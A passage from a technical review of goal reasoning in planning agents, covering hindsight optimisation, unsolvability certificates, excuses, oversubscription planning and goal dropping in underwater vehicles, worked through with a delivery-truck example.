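Klenk and colleagues compared the goal-reasoning agent with one that planned only once and one that replanned but kept its initial goal. According to Paredes and Ruml, the goal-reasoning agent did better than both, and it beat planning without a goal reasoner in all three game scenarios. Molineaux and colleagues concluded that each of ARTUE's components was necessary to its performance.

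These results show that replanning for the initial goal is a poor strategy in such scenarios, but they don't isolate the reason. In Scouting, for example, destroying the submarine earned a reward, but an agent whose only goal was to identify vessels had no reason to hunt it, however well it planned. The replanning agent lacked both ARTUE's ability to change its goals and its expert rules about which new goals were worth adopting.

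The scenarios also mix several kinds of change. Only Exploration clearly involves an unreachable goal. Rescuing people in Iceberg is a new goal that is valuable in itself, while seeking shelter may be a way to deliver the cargo safely. In Resource Gathering, if the player wants titanium and doesn't care where it comes from, going to a closer deposit is plan repair.

### Planning over sampled worlds

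Paredes and Ruml accepted that agents should respond to unexpected events in these ways, but argued that the right planner could produce these responses without a separate goal reasoner. Their planner uses *hindsight optimisation*, a method for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. It works from a list of rewards and costs, rather than a goal such as "collect the titanium at this location", and aims for the highest total reward after costs.

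The planner first samples several complete worlds that fit what the agent has observed. In one sampled world an enemy may be to the north, and in another to the east. For each action it could take now, the planner finds the best continuation in every sampled world, assuming that world is the real one. It then takes the action with the best average result. After observing what happens, it repeats the process with new samples.

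If there are N sampled worlds w₁, …, w_N, the estimated cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + (1/N) Σᵢ plancost(s′, wᵢ),

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, s′ is the state that follows it, and plancost is the cost of the best continuation in a given world. The planner chooses the action with the lowest Q. Rewards count as negative costs.

Paredes and Ruml tested this planner in Harvester World, a small grid designed to capture the main features of the game scenarios. A harvester collects food and brings it to a base, sometimes with a defender to protect it from an enemy. The agent earns 50 points for each delivery. It loses 1 point each time the harvester moves, 1 point for each cell the defender crosses, and 10 points whenever the harvester and the enemy are in the same cell.

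They ran one instance of Resource Gathering, on a strip of ten cells for ten time steps. The agent knew about food in cell 7, but it found some in cell 4 on the way and turned back to deliver that. The harvester picks up food automatically and was already carrying some, so continuing to cell 7 and back would have taken six extra moves for no extra food. The agent changed its destination without any component for changing goals. Its underlying aim was still to deliver food, so this was a change of plan.

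The Escort experiment used ten instances of 100 time steps each, with ten sampled worlds at every step. In the illustrated example, the harvester set off with the defender before the agent had seen an enemy. To see why this can be sensible, suppose that bringing the defender one cell further loses 1 point and prevents a possible encounter that would lose 10. Considering only that step, an escort is worthwhile if the enemy would otherwise catch the harvester in more than one of the ten sampled worlds. Goal-driven autonomy responds only after an observation differs from what was expected, but this planner can prepare for an enemy before that happens.

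The single Explore instance comes closest to giving up a goal. The agent knew the locations of two pieces of food but not of the obstacles. It went towards one piece, discovered that obstacles blocked the way, and went to the other. Plans involving the first piece could no longer improve the reward, so the agent abandoned that piece without a special rule.

Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal-reasoning agent in Harvester World, and they described the planner's behaviour without reporting how many points it earned. Their tests covered only twelve instances in total. They show that a planner can behave in these ways, but not whether it does so as well as ARTUE or how reliable it would be in larger worlds.

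The planner can also give up food that it could profitably reach. In the Explore test, it looked only ten time steps ahead. A delivery earns 50 points and each move loses 1, so a journey of up to 49 moves is worthwhile. But if the delivery takes more than ten moves, the planner doesn't count the reward, so it scores a long detour no higher than a blocked path. The food in the test really was unreachable, so this problem did not arise. Paredes and Ruml mention that a planner could add an estimate of the reward beyond its horizon, which should help.

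Hindsight optimisation also isn't guaranteed to find the best action, even with unlimited samples. The planner treats each sampled world as fully known, so it can undervalue gathering information. Suppose two 10 km roads lead to a customer, and exactly one is open. The north road has a 60 per cent chance of being open, but the driver would have to go 9 km to find out. The driver could instead phone to find out, which costs as much as driving 2 km.

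Calling first costs 12 in total. Driving north and turning back if necessary costs 10 if the road is open and 9 + 9 + 10 = 28 if it isn't, so the average is 17.2. But in the sampled worlds where the north road is closed, the planner assumes that the driver will turn back after the first kilometre, for a cost of 12. It therefore estimates the average cost of setting off north as 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8, and chooses to drive north rather than call. Better planning here requires a different planner, because more computing power alone would not correct the error.

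Paredes and Ruml argue that a planner can perform goal reasoning implicitly, not that agents can do without it. The planner in effect formulates a new goal when it samples a world with food in a new place, and it selects among goals when it picks the most rewarding order in which to collect the food.

They also doubt that one planner could handle the problems that emergency responders or battalion commanders face, and suggest using several planners at different levels of detail. An upper planner might choose to rescue survivors and then treat the wounded, and a lower planner would take each of these steps as its goal. Whenever the upper planner revised its plan, the lower planner would get a new goal. As with the cyclist's flat tyre, the change of goal would be a plan repair for the system as a whole.

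### Defending cargo ships

McKenney and Ruml extended the argument with a larger test, closer to ARTUE's naval scenarios. In their domain, Navy Defense, the agent is a Navy ship that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines on a grid. It detects submarines only in its own cell and adjacent cells, including diagonal ones, and automatically damages any in that range. It doesn't know how many submarines there are.

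The planner's only objective is to minimise cost. Each move of the Navy ship costs 1. Damage to the Navy ship costs 10 and its loss costs 40, while damage to a cargo ship costs 20 and its loss costs 80. The agent has no goal of patrolling and gets no reward for sinking submarines.

McKenney and Ruml generated 200 seven-by-seven worlds, each with four cargo ships and one to three submarines. They ran every strategy three times in each world, for 30 time steps per run. Hindsight optimisation used 30 sampled worlds and looked five steps ahead. Its model of the submarines was slightly wrong. In the model, each submarine pursued a randomly chosen cargo ship until that ship sank, but the actual submarines switched to whichever ship they could intercept sooner.

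They compared the planner with several simpler strategies. One ship stayed still and another moved at random. A third patrolled a fixed rectangle, much like the agent in ARTUE's tests that planned only once. A fourth was similar to the replanning agent. It patrolled until it saw an attack on a nearby cargo ship and then moved to protect it.

Hindsight optimisation had a lower average cost than all of these. Only an agent that could see every submarine did better. The planner also began to patrol without being told to. In one example, it believed there were no submarines and stayed still to avoid the cost of moving. When submarines attacked two cargo ships at once, it revised its beliefs and began to respond.

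Another version of the planner never updated its beliefs about where the submarines were. It performed worse than the full planner but far better than the ship that patrolled and reacted to attacks. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from considering, before any attack, what submarines might do. An agent that waits until something goes wrong misses this, whether it then replans or changes its goals.

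The experiment gives stronger evidence than Harvester World, but McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE. They showed, in a different and simpler domain, that their planner beats strategies similar to the ones ARTUE had beaten. This is not enough to support their claim that hindsight optimisation works just as well as goal-driven autonomy.

Their criticism of the earlier evidence is more convincing. Molineaux and colleagues had found that ARTUE did worse without its goal-reasoning component, but this shows only that ARTUE depends on that component. McKenney and Ruml compare the experiment to taking the carburettor out of a petrol engine. The engine will stop, but a vehicle with fuel injection or an electric motor doesn't need a carburettor.

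### Where the rewards come from

A reward-maximising planner doesn't need a list of goals, but someone still has to decide what earns a reward, because the planning method doesn't determine which outcome is right. In Navy Defense, the penalty for losing a cargo ship is twice that for losing the Navy ship. McKenney and Ruml would therefore expect the agent to sacrifice itself if one of the two had to sink in the last time step. If they had swapped the penalties, the same planner should save itself.

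The same applies to the mortar experiment. A planner that maximised points would build the tower worth 5 points without any explicit goal transformation, but only because the scoring rule gives points for a partly mortared tower. A builder who needed the tower to hold up a roof might accept only a fully mortared one. The scoring rule would then have to give 7 points for that tower and none for the others, and a planner using it would have no reason to build the weaker tower.

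Rewards can also become outdated. Suppose a designer rewards the military unit for holding the town centre. If the fighting moves, the planner will keep seeking that reward, just as it would with a fixed goal. The planner will send the unit to the right area only if the designer tied the reward to the fighting. Hindsight optimisation can handle a pointless target when its rewards represent the purpose behind that target, but it can't account for a purpose that its rewards leave out.

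Aha argues that goal reasoning is useful when designers cannot write a function in advance that gives the right goal for every situation. If they could, goal reasoning would only involve looking up the answer.

A reward function is easier to write than a complete list of situations and goals. In Harvester World, the designers supply only a few numbers, and the planner uses them to compare routes and decide when to bring the defender, even in situations that nobody listed. This is an advantage over writing a separate rule for each event. ARTUE also depends on its designers, who have to write its rules and rank its goals. McKenney and Ruml point out that a planner can estimate how much reward the agent would lose from each outcome in the current situation, which a fixed ranking can't do.

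But a short list of rewards can omit something important. If the planner for a Navy ship counts only movement, damage and lost ships, rescuing people from the water does not improve a plan's score. McKenney and Ruml suggest adding rescues to their domain in future work. For the planner to choose rescues, they would presumably have to add a reward for saving people or a penalty for leaving them behind. ARTUE would need a rule written by an expert, so with either method someone must still recognise that rescue matters.

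Rewards do solve one problem that goal transformations leave open. If an agent loses points for every goal it drops, it has a reason not to retract them all. The planner can then compare the points lost by lowering a goal with the points lost by repairing the plan. In the mortar domain, fetching two pieces of mortar would be worthwhile if the agent lost fewer points by fetching them than the 2 points they would add to the tower.

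This comparison can be a disadvantage when someone expects the agent to achieve the whole goal. Suppose the delivery truck's designer values the delivery at B as much as 4 litres of fuel. At A, the planner will skip B to save 5 litres, even though the truck has enough fuel to deliver everything. This plan is the best one for the planner's rewards, but it leaves out a delivery that the customer requested and a repaired plan would have made.

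Raising the value of the delivery above 5 litres would correct the choice here, but a longer detour could bring the problem back. The designer could instead make every delivery a requirement and use fuel consumption only to choose among plans that meet all the requirements. The planner would then take the 15-litre route, and it would consider dropping B only if it had reason to conclude that no plan could meet all the requirements.

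## How can an agent tell that no repair exists?

An agent may fail to find a repair for four reasons. Its repair method may be too limited, its planner may run out of time, the planner may search everything its model allows and find nothing, or the goal may be impossible in the world. In each case the agent has no plan, so it can easily mistake one case for another.

| Finding | Example with the truck at A | What follows |
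|---|---|---|
| One repair method failed | With 16 litres, no detour allows the old order of deliveries | Another method may find a plan |
| The planner ran out of time | The driver has to leave before checking every route | The goal may be feasible or infeasible |
| The planner searched its whole model | With 14 litres, no route over the open roads makes both deliveries and gets home | The goal is infeasible if the model is right |
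| The goal is impossible in the world | Nobody could get the goods to B today by any means | The goal is infeasible, but no search can prove it |

An agent can prove that a goal is infeasible only by searching the whole model and covering every plan for the goal, and the proof applies only to that model. In the experiments by Zaidins and colleagues, REWRITE sometimes proved that no repair existed under its own definition of repair in cases where SHOPFIXER could still find one.

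### The truck with 16 litres and with 14

With 16 litres left at A, the driver can still deliver everything by the 15-litre route through C and B. Suppose instead that the truck burned more fuel than expected on the way to A and has only 14 litres left. The driver could try that route and the two detours, find that they all need too much fuel, and conclude that no route will work. That would be correct, but the driver wouldn't have established it without checking the many other routes, including some that visit the same place twice.

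The full goal is infeasible with 14 litres of fuel because every route that achieves it needs at least 15. The truck still has to reach three places (B, C and the depot), so it needs at least three drives. With the bridge closed, the only three-drive route that ends at the depot is A–C–B–depot, which uses 15 litres. Any other route has at least four drives, and every road uses at least 4 litres, so the total is at least 16.

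This proof assumes that the map shows every road, the fuel figures are right, the truck can't refuel and the bridge stays closed. If the bridge is a drawbridge that will come down in ten minutes, the driver can wait and then take the original route, which needs exactly 14 litres.

### Why the general test is hard

The truck's problem is small enough to settle by hand. For planning in general, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. Nebel and Koehler built on this result in their analysis of plan reuse.

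The difficulty comes from the number of states. A task with 40 facts has about a trillion possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Bylander describes a way to search for such a plan without storing it. To check whether some plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as a midpoint and checks each half in the same way. With a trillion states, it stores only about 40 midpoints at once, so it needs little memory, but it may take extremely long to run.

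Bylander also showed that any computation that uses a reasonable amount of memory can be written as a planning task in which each step of the computation is an action. A method that solved every planning task quickly could therefore also quickly solve any problem solvable with that much memory. In this sense, proving that no plan exists is no easier than proving that one does, because a method that can always tell whether a plan exists settles both questions.

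The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, both requiring facts to be true, and at most two effects. It becomes NP-complete if actions can only make facts true, because each useful action then adds at least one fact, so a plan needs no more actions than there are facts. It becomes easy if, for example, each action changes a single fact and its preconditions only require facts to be true. A slightly modified blocks world meets this condition, and the planner can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up.

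Some richer kinds of planning have no complete test for whether a task is unsolvable. Pozanco and colleagues describe planning in which actions can create new objects. If a plan exists, a systematic search will eventually find it, but no algorithm can recognise every task that has no plan. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) notes that hybrid planning problems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, are also undecidable in general. An agent in such a domain may still prove that a particular goal is infeasible, but it isn't guaranteed an answer, however long it searches.

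### Proofs that others can check

Anyone can check a plan by simulating it. When a planner reports that no plan exists, it usually gives no similar way to check its claim, and the report may be due to a software bug or a hardware fault. To discourage guessing, the rules of the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported one task in it as unsolvable.

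Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, introduced a form of proof that a separate program can check. The certificate is a set of states with three properties:

1. The current state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

A plan would have to start inside the set and finish outside it, which the third property rules out. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all states the agent can reach has these properties. A planner can often use a larger set that is easier to describe.

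For the truck, the certificate can be built from a table of the fuel it still needs, in litres, with the bridge closed.

| Deliveries left | At the depot | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| C only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The set contains every state in which the tank holds less than the figure in the table. The truck at A with 14 litres is in the set, because it needs 15. No goal state is in the set, because a truck at the depot with no deliveries left needs 0 litres and can't have less. The truck can't leave the set, because no drive reduces the figure by more than the fuel it uses, and making a delivery changes neither the figure nor the fuel. Driving from A to C, for example, uses 5 litres and reduces the figure from 15 to 10. A checker can confirm all this without knowing how the planner found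 the figures.

Eriksson and colleagues described their sets with logical formulas, chosen so that the checking time grows moderately with the size of the certificate. They modified the Fast Downward planner to produce certificates and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks with two heuristics (estimates that guide the search). The planner had 30 minutes for each task and the checker had four hours.

| Heuristic | Solved by the ordinary planner | Solved with a certificate | Certificate verified |
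|---|---|---|---|
| h-max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

"Solved" here means that the planner established that no plan existed. Producing certificates took a lot of computation, but Eriksson and colleagues had not optimised either program. A timeout is poor evidence of whether a plan exists. With either heuristic, the ordinary planner reached no answer on more than two thirds of the tasks, although all of them were unsolvable. In the itinerary tests, hierarchical repair ran out of time on trips that did have a solution.

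*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) later extended certificates to prove that no plan costs less than a given bound. It showed how A*, a standard search algorithm, can produce these proofs with modest overhead. If we treat the truck's fuel as a cost, a certificate with a bound of 15 litres proves that no plan works with less fuel than that. From the certificate and the 15-litre plan together, the driver also learns that one more litre would be enough.

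Bounds of this kind are reliable only if they never overestimate the remaining cost. If the table gave 16 litres for the truck at A, a planner would wrongly reject the delivery round when the tank held 15. *LeanPlan* (2026) uses language models to generate heuristics and the proof assistant Lean to check proofs that these heuristics never overestimate. The proofs apply only to tasks that meet certain conditions, which the system also checks. In the blocks world, for instance, each block must start with at most one other block on top of it.

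Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, study tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. They translate the task into timed automata, a standard model of systems with clocks, so that existing tools can analyse it. A proof about the automata applies to the original task only if the translation is correct, so they formally verify the translation. They also point out that, for most kinds of planning, certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE, which most researchers consider different, are the same.

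Agents that use language models still need a complete search to establish that no repair exists. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes an agent that combines language models with a planner. Checks made while the agent runs can guarantee that each action's preconditions hold, whatever the models propose. But proving that no plan exists requires an exhaustive search, not just a model's statement that the task can't be done.

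### When the model is wrong

A certificate that no plan exists can be correct for the agent's model even though the goal is feasible, because the model may be wrong. An agent that finds no plan should therefore check whether its model is accurate, and the failure often contains clues to any errors.

*A Functional Taxonomy of Abstract Plan Failures* (Owens, 1991) describes a robot vehicle that runs low on fuel because it can't find a fuel cache where it expected one. The vehicle may have navigated badly, in which case it should work out where it is and keep looking. But someone may also have stolen the fuel, in which case it should turn back or call for help.

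Owens distinguishes recovering from a failure from correcting the knowledge that caused it. To recover, the vehicle needs an explanation that includes something it can change now. It also needs to find the bad decision that led to the failure if it is to avoid repeating it. Perhaps it should have expected theft, or taken on more fuel when it had the chance. Some gaps in knowledge are hard for an agent to find alone. For example, a person who doesn't know that cars need petrol can't explain why the car has stopped.

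An agent also has to tell a lasting change from a single accident. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues proposed that agents label each action as functional, suspect or deprecated. An action becomes suspect when it starts to fail and deprecated after repeated failures. If a Mars rover fails once to reach a waypoint, it tries again. If the failure persists, it looks for another route using actions it already has, and learns a new description of the faulty action only if that doesn't work. Stringer and colleagues caution that learning from failure may be unsafe for some machines, such as drones, for which a controlled stop may be better.

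*Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes a working version of the learning step. The agent keeps a log of recent actions and their outcomes. When an action has failed often enough, the agent weights the outcomes of those failures, with recent ones counting more, and adopts the outcome with the highest total as the action's new effect. Suppose a robot has failed four times to get from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1. The first two attempts took it to waypoint 3, and the last two left it at waypoint 0. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, waypoint 3 scores 1 + 2 = 3 and waypoint 0 scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the robot records staying at waypoint 0 as the action's new effect.

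The agent then uses a planner to find a sequence of actions that does what the faulty action used to do. If trying to reach waypoint 1 now takes the robot to waypoint 3, and it can drive from 3 to 1, the planner adds that second move to the plan.

The system's developers tested this on a patrol through waypoints 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, in which the first move had changed so that it took the robot to waypoint 2. They varied the probability that each extra move between waypoints was available and ran the test ten times at each setting. The agent patched its plan in three runs at 10 per cent, seven at 20 per cent, nine at 50 per cent and all ten at each setting of 80 per cent or above.

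Most of the failures were probably cases where no patch existed. The robot could always get from waypoint 2 to 3 and 4, so it needed a move from one of these three to waypoint 1. If each of those moves is available 10 per cent of the time, at least one is available 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), which is close to the result of three in ten.

Even when no patch exists, the goal may still be feasible. The planner was searching for a way to reach waypoint 1 because that was the effect of the faulty action. If the robot only has to get to waypoint 4, it can skip waypoint 1 and continue from 2 to 3 and 4, but it can't do this if it has to inspect every waypoint. The developers suggest that a future version could work out which effects of the faulty action the plan's goal requires. They also expect that some damage will be too severe to repair, and that agents will then need a way to drop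 the goals they can no longer reach.

### Choosing between explanations

Often, several corrections to the model would explain the same failure. The bridge might be closed all day, closed only to heavy vehicles, or raised for a few minutes to let a ship through. An agent that settles on the wrong explanation may overlook a plan that would work.

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, studied this problem with simulated two-stage devices. A rule hidden from the controller determines which settings each stage accepts. The controller starts with a wrong rule and a few observations, which usually fit several corrected rules. It can try a pair of settings, run a test at a cost, or complete the task with a backup that costs 8.

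In one case, a controller that relied on a single correction from a language model went straight to the backup. Another controller assigned a probability of one half to that correction and divided the rest equally among all the corrections that fitted the observations. It estimated a 27.8 per cent chance that the second stage would accept a certain setting. Acceptance would reduce the expected cost of the task from 8 to 3.41, so the expected saving from a test was 0.278 × (8 − 3.41) ≈ 1.28, more than the test's cost of 1. The stage accepted the setting, and the controller finished the task at a total cost of 4.25, including the test.

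Hwang and Won chose this case to illustrate the method, and the average benefit was much smaller. Across 24 devices, keeping the alternatives without running any tests reduced costs by 2.14 per cent compared with trusting the language model's correction. Testing could also cost more than it saved when setting up the device first added to the cost. In the case above, a controller that gave every correction equal weight had a cost of only 3.25, because it tried the right settings without a test.

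A test is useful only if some result would change what the agent does. The driver with 14 litres needs to know why the bridge is closed, because the delivery to B may depend on the reason, but the driver with 16 litres can take the 15-litre route regardless.

### Excuses

An agent can also ask what would have to be different for a plan to exist. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) define an "excuse" as a change to the starting state, possibly including new objects, that would make the task solvable. They were working on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If its vision system missed an object on the table, the planner might find no way to carry out an order involving that object.

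In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. The doors to rooms 1 and 2 are both locked. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The robot could succeed if the door to room 1 were unlocked, if it had the key to that door, or if the door to room 2 were unlocked.

An excuse can't change facts that contribute directly to the goal. Otherwise the agent could always say that it would succeed if it were already in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues then define three standards:

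- An excuse is *acceptable* if it contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 fails this test, because moving one would be enough.
- An acceptable excuse is *good* if no better excuse explains it. An unlocked door to room 1 is not a good excuse, because the robot could unlock that door itself if the door to room 2 were open. (Two excuses that explain each other can both be good.)
- A good excuse is *perfect* if its changes have the lowest total cost, using costs that someone has assigned to each kind of change.

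The truck with 14 litres has two simple excuses. It could complete its round if the bridge were open or if the tank held one more litre. The driver can ask when the bridge will reopen and whether anyone nearby can spare some fuel. An excuse can also point to a faulty observation. If the household robot's excuse is that there is no cup on the table, it should look at the table again before it reports failure.

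Göbelbecker and colleagues compute excuses by adding artificial actions that change the starting state. The planner can use these only at the beginning of a plan, and each carries a penalty so large that the planner uses as few as possible. The artificial actions in the optimal plan make up the excuse. If the number of new objects is limited, finding an excuse this way is generally as hard as planning. Without a limit, no algorithm can always tell whether an excuse exists.

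They tested the method by removing facts and objects from solvable problems in three standard domains. A fast search that didn't guarantee the lowest cost found most excuses within a few seconds, but on the storage problems it sometimes took more than ten minutes, and it found no excuse for the two largest. A search for the lowest-cost excuse often reached the 30-minute limit.

A certificate proves that the model has no plan but doesn't indicate what to do about it. An agent can use an excuse to identify what might help, although *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) points out that excuses don't give an intuitive explanation of why the task is unsolvable.

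### Changing the actions, the state or the goal

Herzig, Menezes and colleagues (2014), in *On the revision of planning tasks*, distinguish three ways to make an unsolvable task solvable: change the available actions, the initial state or the goal. They reduce changing the actions to changing the initial state by giving each possible action an extra precondition, a fact that is true only if the action is available. Adding an action then means making its fact true in the initial state. We already treated the truck's bridge this way, since the drive from A to B exists as an action but requires an open road.

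In one example, a robot has to enter a locked room, but the key is inside. If the robot may change the initial state, the smallest change is either to put the key outside or to open the door. If it may change the goal, it looks for the reachable states closest to the original goal. But the robot can't do anything from where it stands, so the only reachable state is the current one, and the closest feasible goal is to stay outside the locked room with the key still inside.

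A planner can always make a task solvable by changing the goal enough, so finding a plan for the changed goal doesn't show that the change was justified. An agent needs evidence to change the actions or the initial state, because these describe the world, and a plan based on a false correction will fail when the agent tries it. The goal describes what someone wants, so it can't be false in this way.

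Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that can make even two of these kinds of change, and no systematic way for an agent to compare the changes. So most systems that can change their goals can't consider whether to correct their model instead.

Suppose the driver has confirmed that the bridge will stay closed all day, the fuel gauge is right, and nobody can spare any fuel. The driver now has good reason to change the goal, but proving the goal infeasible doesn't determine what the new goal should be. With 14 litres, the truck can deliver to B and return to the depot, or deliver to C and return. It can also deliver to both, but it would end at B with 4 litres left, too little to return.

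## Which goals should give way when resources run short, and by how much?

To choose a reduced goal for the truck at A with 14 litres of fuel, the driver needs to know what each part of the original goal is worth. Suppose the delivery to B adds 30 points, the delivery to C adds 20, and each litre of fuel used subtracts 1. The table shows the total for each option, for two possible values of having the truck back at the depot tonight.

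| Option | Fuel (litres) | Return worth 10 | Return worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to C and return | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Deliver to B and return | 14 | 26 | 56 |
| Deliver to both and stop at B | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Return at once | 4 | 6 | 36 |

If nobody needs the truck tomorrow, returning it may be worth only 10 points, and the driver should make both deliveries and leave the truck at B. If another driver needs it first thing in the morning, returning it may be worth 40 points, and the best option is to deliver to B and go home. The best option changes when the return is worth 24 points. The truck's presence at the depot is one of the four facts in G, so it can give way like the others. A driver could easily overlook the option of stopping at B, because the deliveries look like the goal and the return looks like routine.

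The fuel each delivery needs depends on whether the driver also makes the other, so the driver can't work out the two amounts separately and drop the delivery that needs more. Going straight home takes 4 litres. Adding C alone brings the total to 10, adding B alone brings it to 14, and adding both brings it to 15. The delivery to C therefore takes 6 extra litres if the truck isn't going to B, but only 1 if it is.

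The calculation changes again if a delivery can be postponed. Suppose the truck must be home tonight, the return is worth 40 points, and tomorrow the truck can refuel and make the missing delivery on a 10-litre round trip. If neither customer minds the delay, delivering to C today and B tomorrow earns 70 points in total, and the opposite order earns 66. B should come first only if its delivery would lose over 4 points more than C's from a day's delay. So the driver needs to know how much value each delivery would lose by waiting, which may be little even for a valuable one.

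### Dropping goals as part of planning

An agent faces oversubscription when it has more goals than it has the resources to achieve. The planner itself then selects the best set of goals, a problem for which Pozanco and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Smith.

One version gives the planner a fixed budget. The planner looks for the most valuable set of goals that it can achieve within the budget, and it has no reason to spend less. The *net-benefit* version subtracts the cost of the plan from the value of the goals. If v(g) is the value of a goal fact g, the planner looks for the plan π that maximises

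NB(π) = Σ v(g) − c(π),

where the sum covers the facts in G that hold at the end of the plan and c(π) is the plan's cost. The points in the table are net benefits.

In both versions, a plan doesn't have to achieve everything in G. Even the empty plan counts as a solution, so dropping B is a planning decision, like choosing a road. This avoids the problem of the fixed-goal agent in the mortar experiment, which built nothing because it couldn't build the whole tower. But when a classical planner finds no plan for G, it reports a failure that someone can investigate, whereas an oversubscription planner returns a plan that achieves less. Nobody may notice the missing delivery unless the program also lists the goals it dropped.

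The two versions can produce different plans even when the truck has enough fuel for everything. A net-benefit planner may skip B to save fuel, like the reward-maximising planner that valued the delivery at only 4 litres. With 16 litres, a fixed-budget planner will make both deliveries and return, as long as each part of the goal has positive value, because no other plan achieves more. It may therefore use most of the tank on a delivery that is worth very little.

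Either way, someone has to list the goals and their values in advance. Pozanco and colleagues regard having to list every permitted goal as the main limitation of these methods. For example, the planner won't produce a plan that leaves B's goods with the customer at C unless someone has listed that as a permitted goal.

The values can be just as hard to supply. Siler and Cox, in *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences*, point out that an agent is likely to have only incomplete, qualitative knowledge of a person's preferences. They represent the preferences as a partial order, which ranks some pairs of goals and leaves others unranked, and generate a set of optimal plans instead of a single one. If the dispatcher says only that B matters more than C, the planner can rule out delivering to C and returning, because delivering to B and returning is better. But it can't tell whether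 delivering to B and returning is better than delivering to both and stopping at B, because the dispatcher hasn't said how much the return matters, so it can only offer both plans and let someone choose.

### Underwater vehicles that drop and add goals

The calculations so far assume that the driver knows exactly how much fuel each road will take. In *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments*, Harris, Hawes and Dearden (2021) studied an agent without this knowledge, a simulated underwater vehicle that spends months at sea collecting datasets from survey areas. A scientist estimates the value of each dataset beforehand. The vehicle can't recharge its battery, and currents, temperature and growth on the hull all affect how much power it uses. Like the truck, the vehicle earns a reward for finishing in the agreed place, because otherwise the support ship has to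 change its route to collect it.

Harris and colleagues describe the battery use of each action with a normal distribution. To estimate whether the battery will last, they add up the means and the variances of the remaining actions. If the total has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the vehicle has b units of battery left, then

P(success) = Φ((b − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50 per cent if the battery holds exactly the mean requirement, and 84.1 per cent if it holds one standard deviation more. In the experiments, the vehicle considered dropping a goal when the probability fell below 84.1 per cent. (A similar calculation covers the memory that stores the datasets.)

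This rule would exclude having the truck deliver to B and return, even though that plan had the highest net benefit when the return was worth 40 points. The trip needs 14 litres on average and the tank holds 14, so the truck has only a 50 per cent chance of getting home. Delivering to C and returning takes two drives and 10 litres on average. If the standard deviation for each drive is 1 litre, the chance of success is over 99 per cent.

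The rule can also exclude a goal that the agent would probably achieve. With 16 litres in the tank, the 15-litre route through C and B has a 72 per cent chance of success, which is below the threshold. But the driver doesn't have to give up B yet, because the shorter trip that serves only C also begins with the drive to C. If the truck reaches C with more than 11.4 litres left, the rest of the longer route passes the threshold.

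Harris and colleagues use the same idea when they decide where the vehicle should reconsider its goals. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the mission, a planner makes a plan for an initial set of goals. The system places *decision points* after the actions whose resource use is hardest to predict, since the vehicle learns most about its remaining resources there. At each decision point, the planner also prepares a short plan, or *fragment*, for each individual goal.
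2. If the chance of success is too low at a decision point, the system tries removing each goal in turn, along with the actions that served only that goal. It keeps the plans that pass the threshold and chooses the one with the highest score, in which it multiplies rewards by the square of the probability of success. If no plan passes, it removes the goal whose removal gives the best score and tries again.
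3. If there is battery to spare, the system tries to merge fragments for extra goals into the plan. It accepts a new plan only if that plan passes the threshold and has a higher score. It can also schedule an extra goal for later, when the detour may be shorter.

In an extreme case, the system removes every goal, and the vehicle ends the mission and floats to the surface.

Removing a goal can free more of a resource than the agent needed. For example, if the truck drops B, it saves 5 litres when it was only 1 litre short. This is one reason to look for goals to add after removing one, although the system can't restore a goal at the same decision point where it removed it.

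Harris and colleagues edit the existing plan partly to keep the vehicle predictable. They cite research in which expert operators said unpredictable behaviour was their biggest concern about letting underwater vehicles adapt their missions. Using fragments lets operators, in theory, review all of the vehicle's possible actions before it leaves.

The experiments used a map of 20 survey areas. The initial plan collected either five or ten datasets, and the vehicle could add the others if its resources allowed. At the lowest of three resource levels, a vehicle with a fixed plan completed 83.5 per cent of its missions, while one that could change its goals completed 96.6 per cent. The second vehicle earned 7.7 per cent less reward on average when it succeeded, because it had dropped some datasets, but its expected reward per mission was probably still higher. If a failed mission earns nothing,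 that expected reward is about 0.966 × 0.923 = 0.89 of what a successful fixed-plan mission earns, compared with 0.835 for the fixed plan. This rough estimate ignores the cost of losing or recovering a vehicle.

With 10 or 20 per cent more resources, changing goals increased the reward by 7.9 per cent, mainly because the vehicle could add datasets. The reported averages imply that it completed about 95 per cent of these missions, compared with 96 to 97 per cent under the fixed plan, presumably because the extra datasets used up some of its safety margin.

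### Unexpected use is not always a shortage

Harris and colleagues also tested a different trigger for changing goals. Their main method checks whether the remaining battery is enough for the remaining plan. The alternative compares the battery used so far with the forecast and considers dropping a goal if use is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

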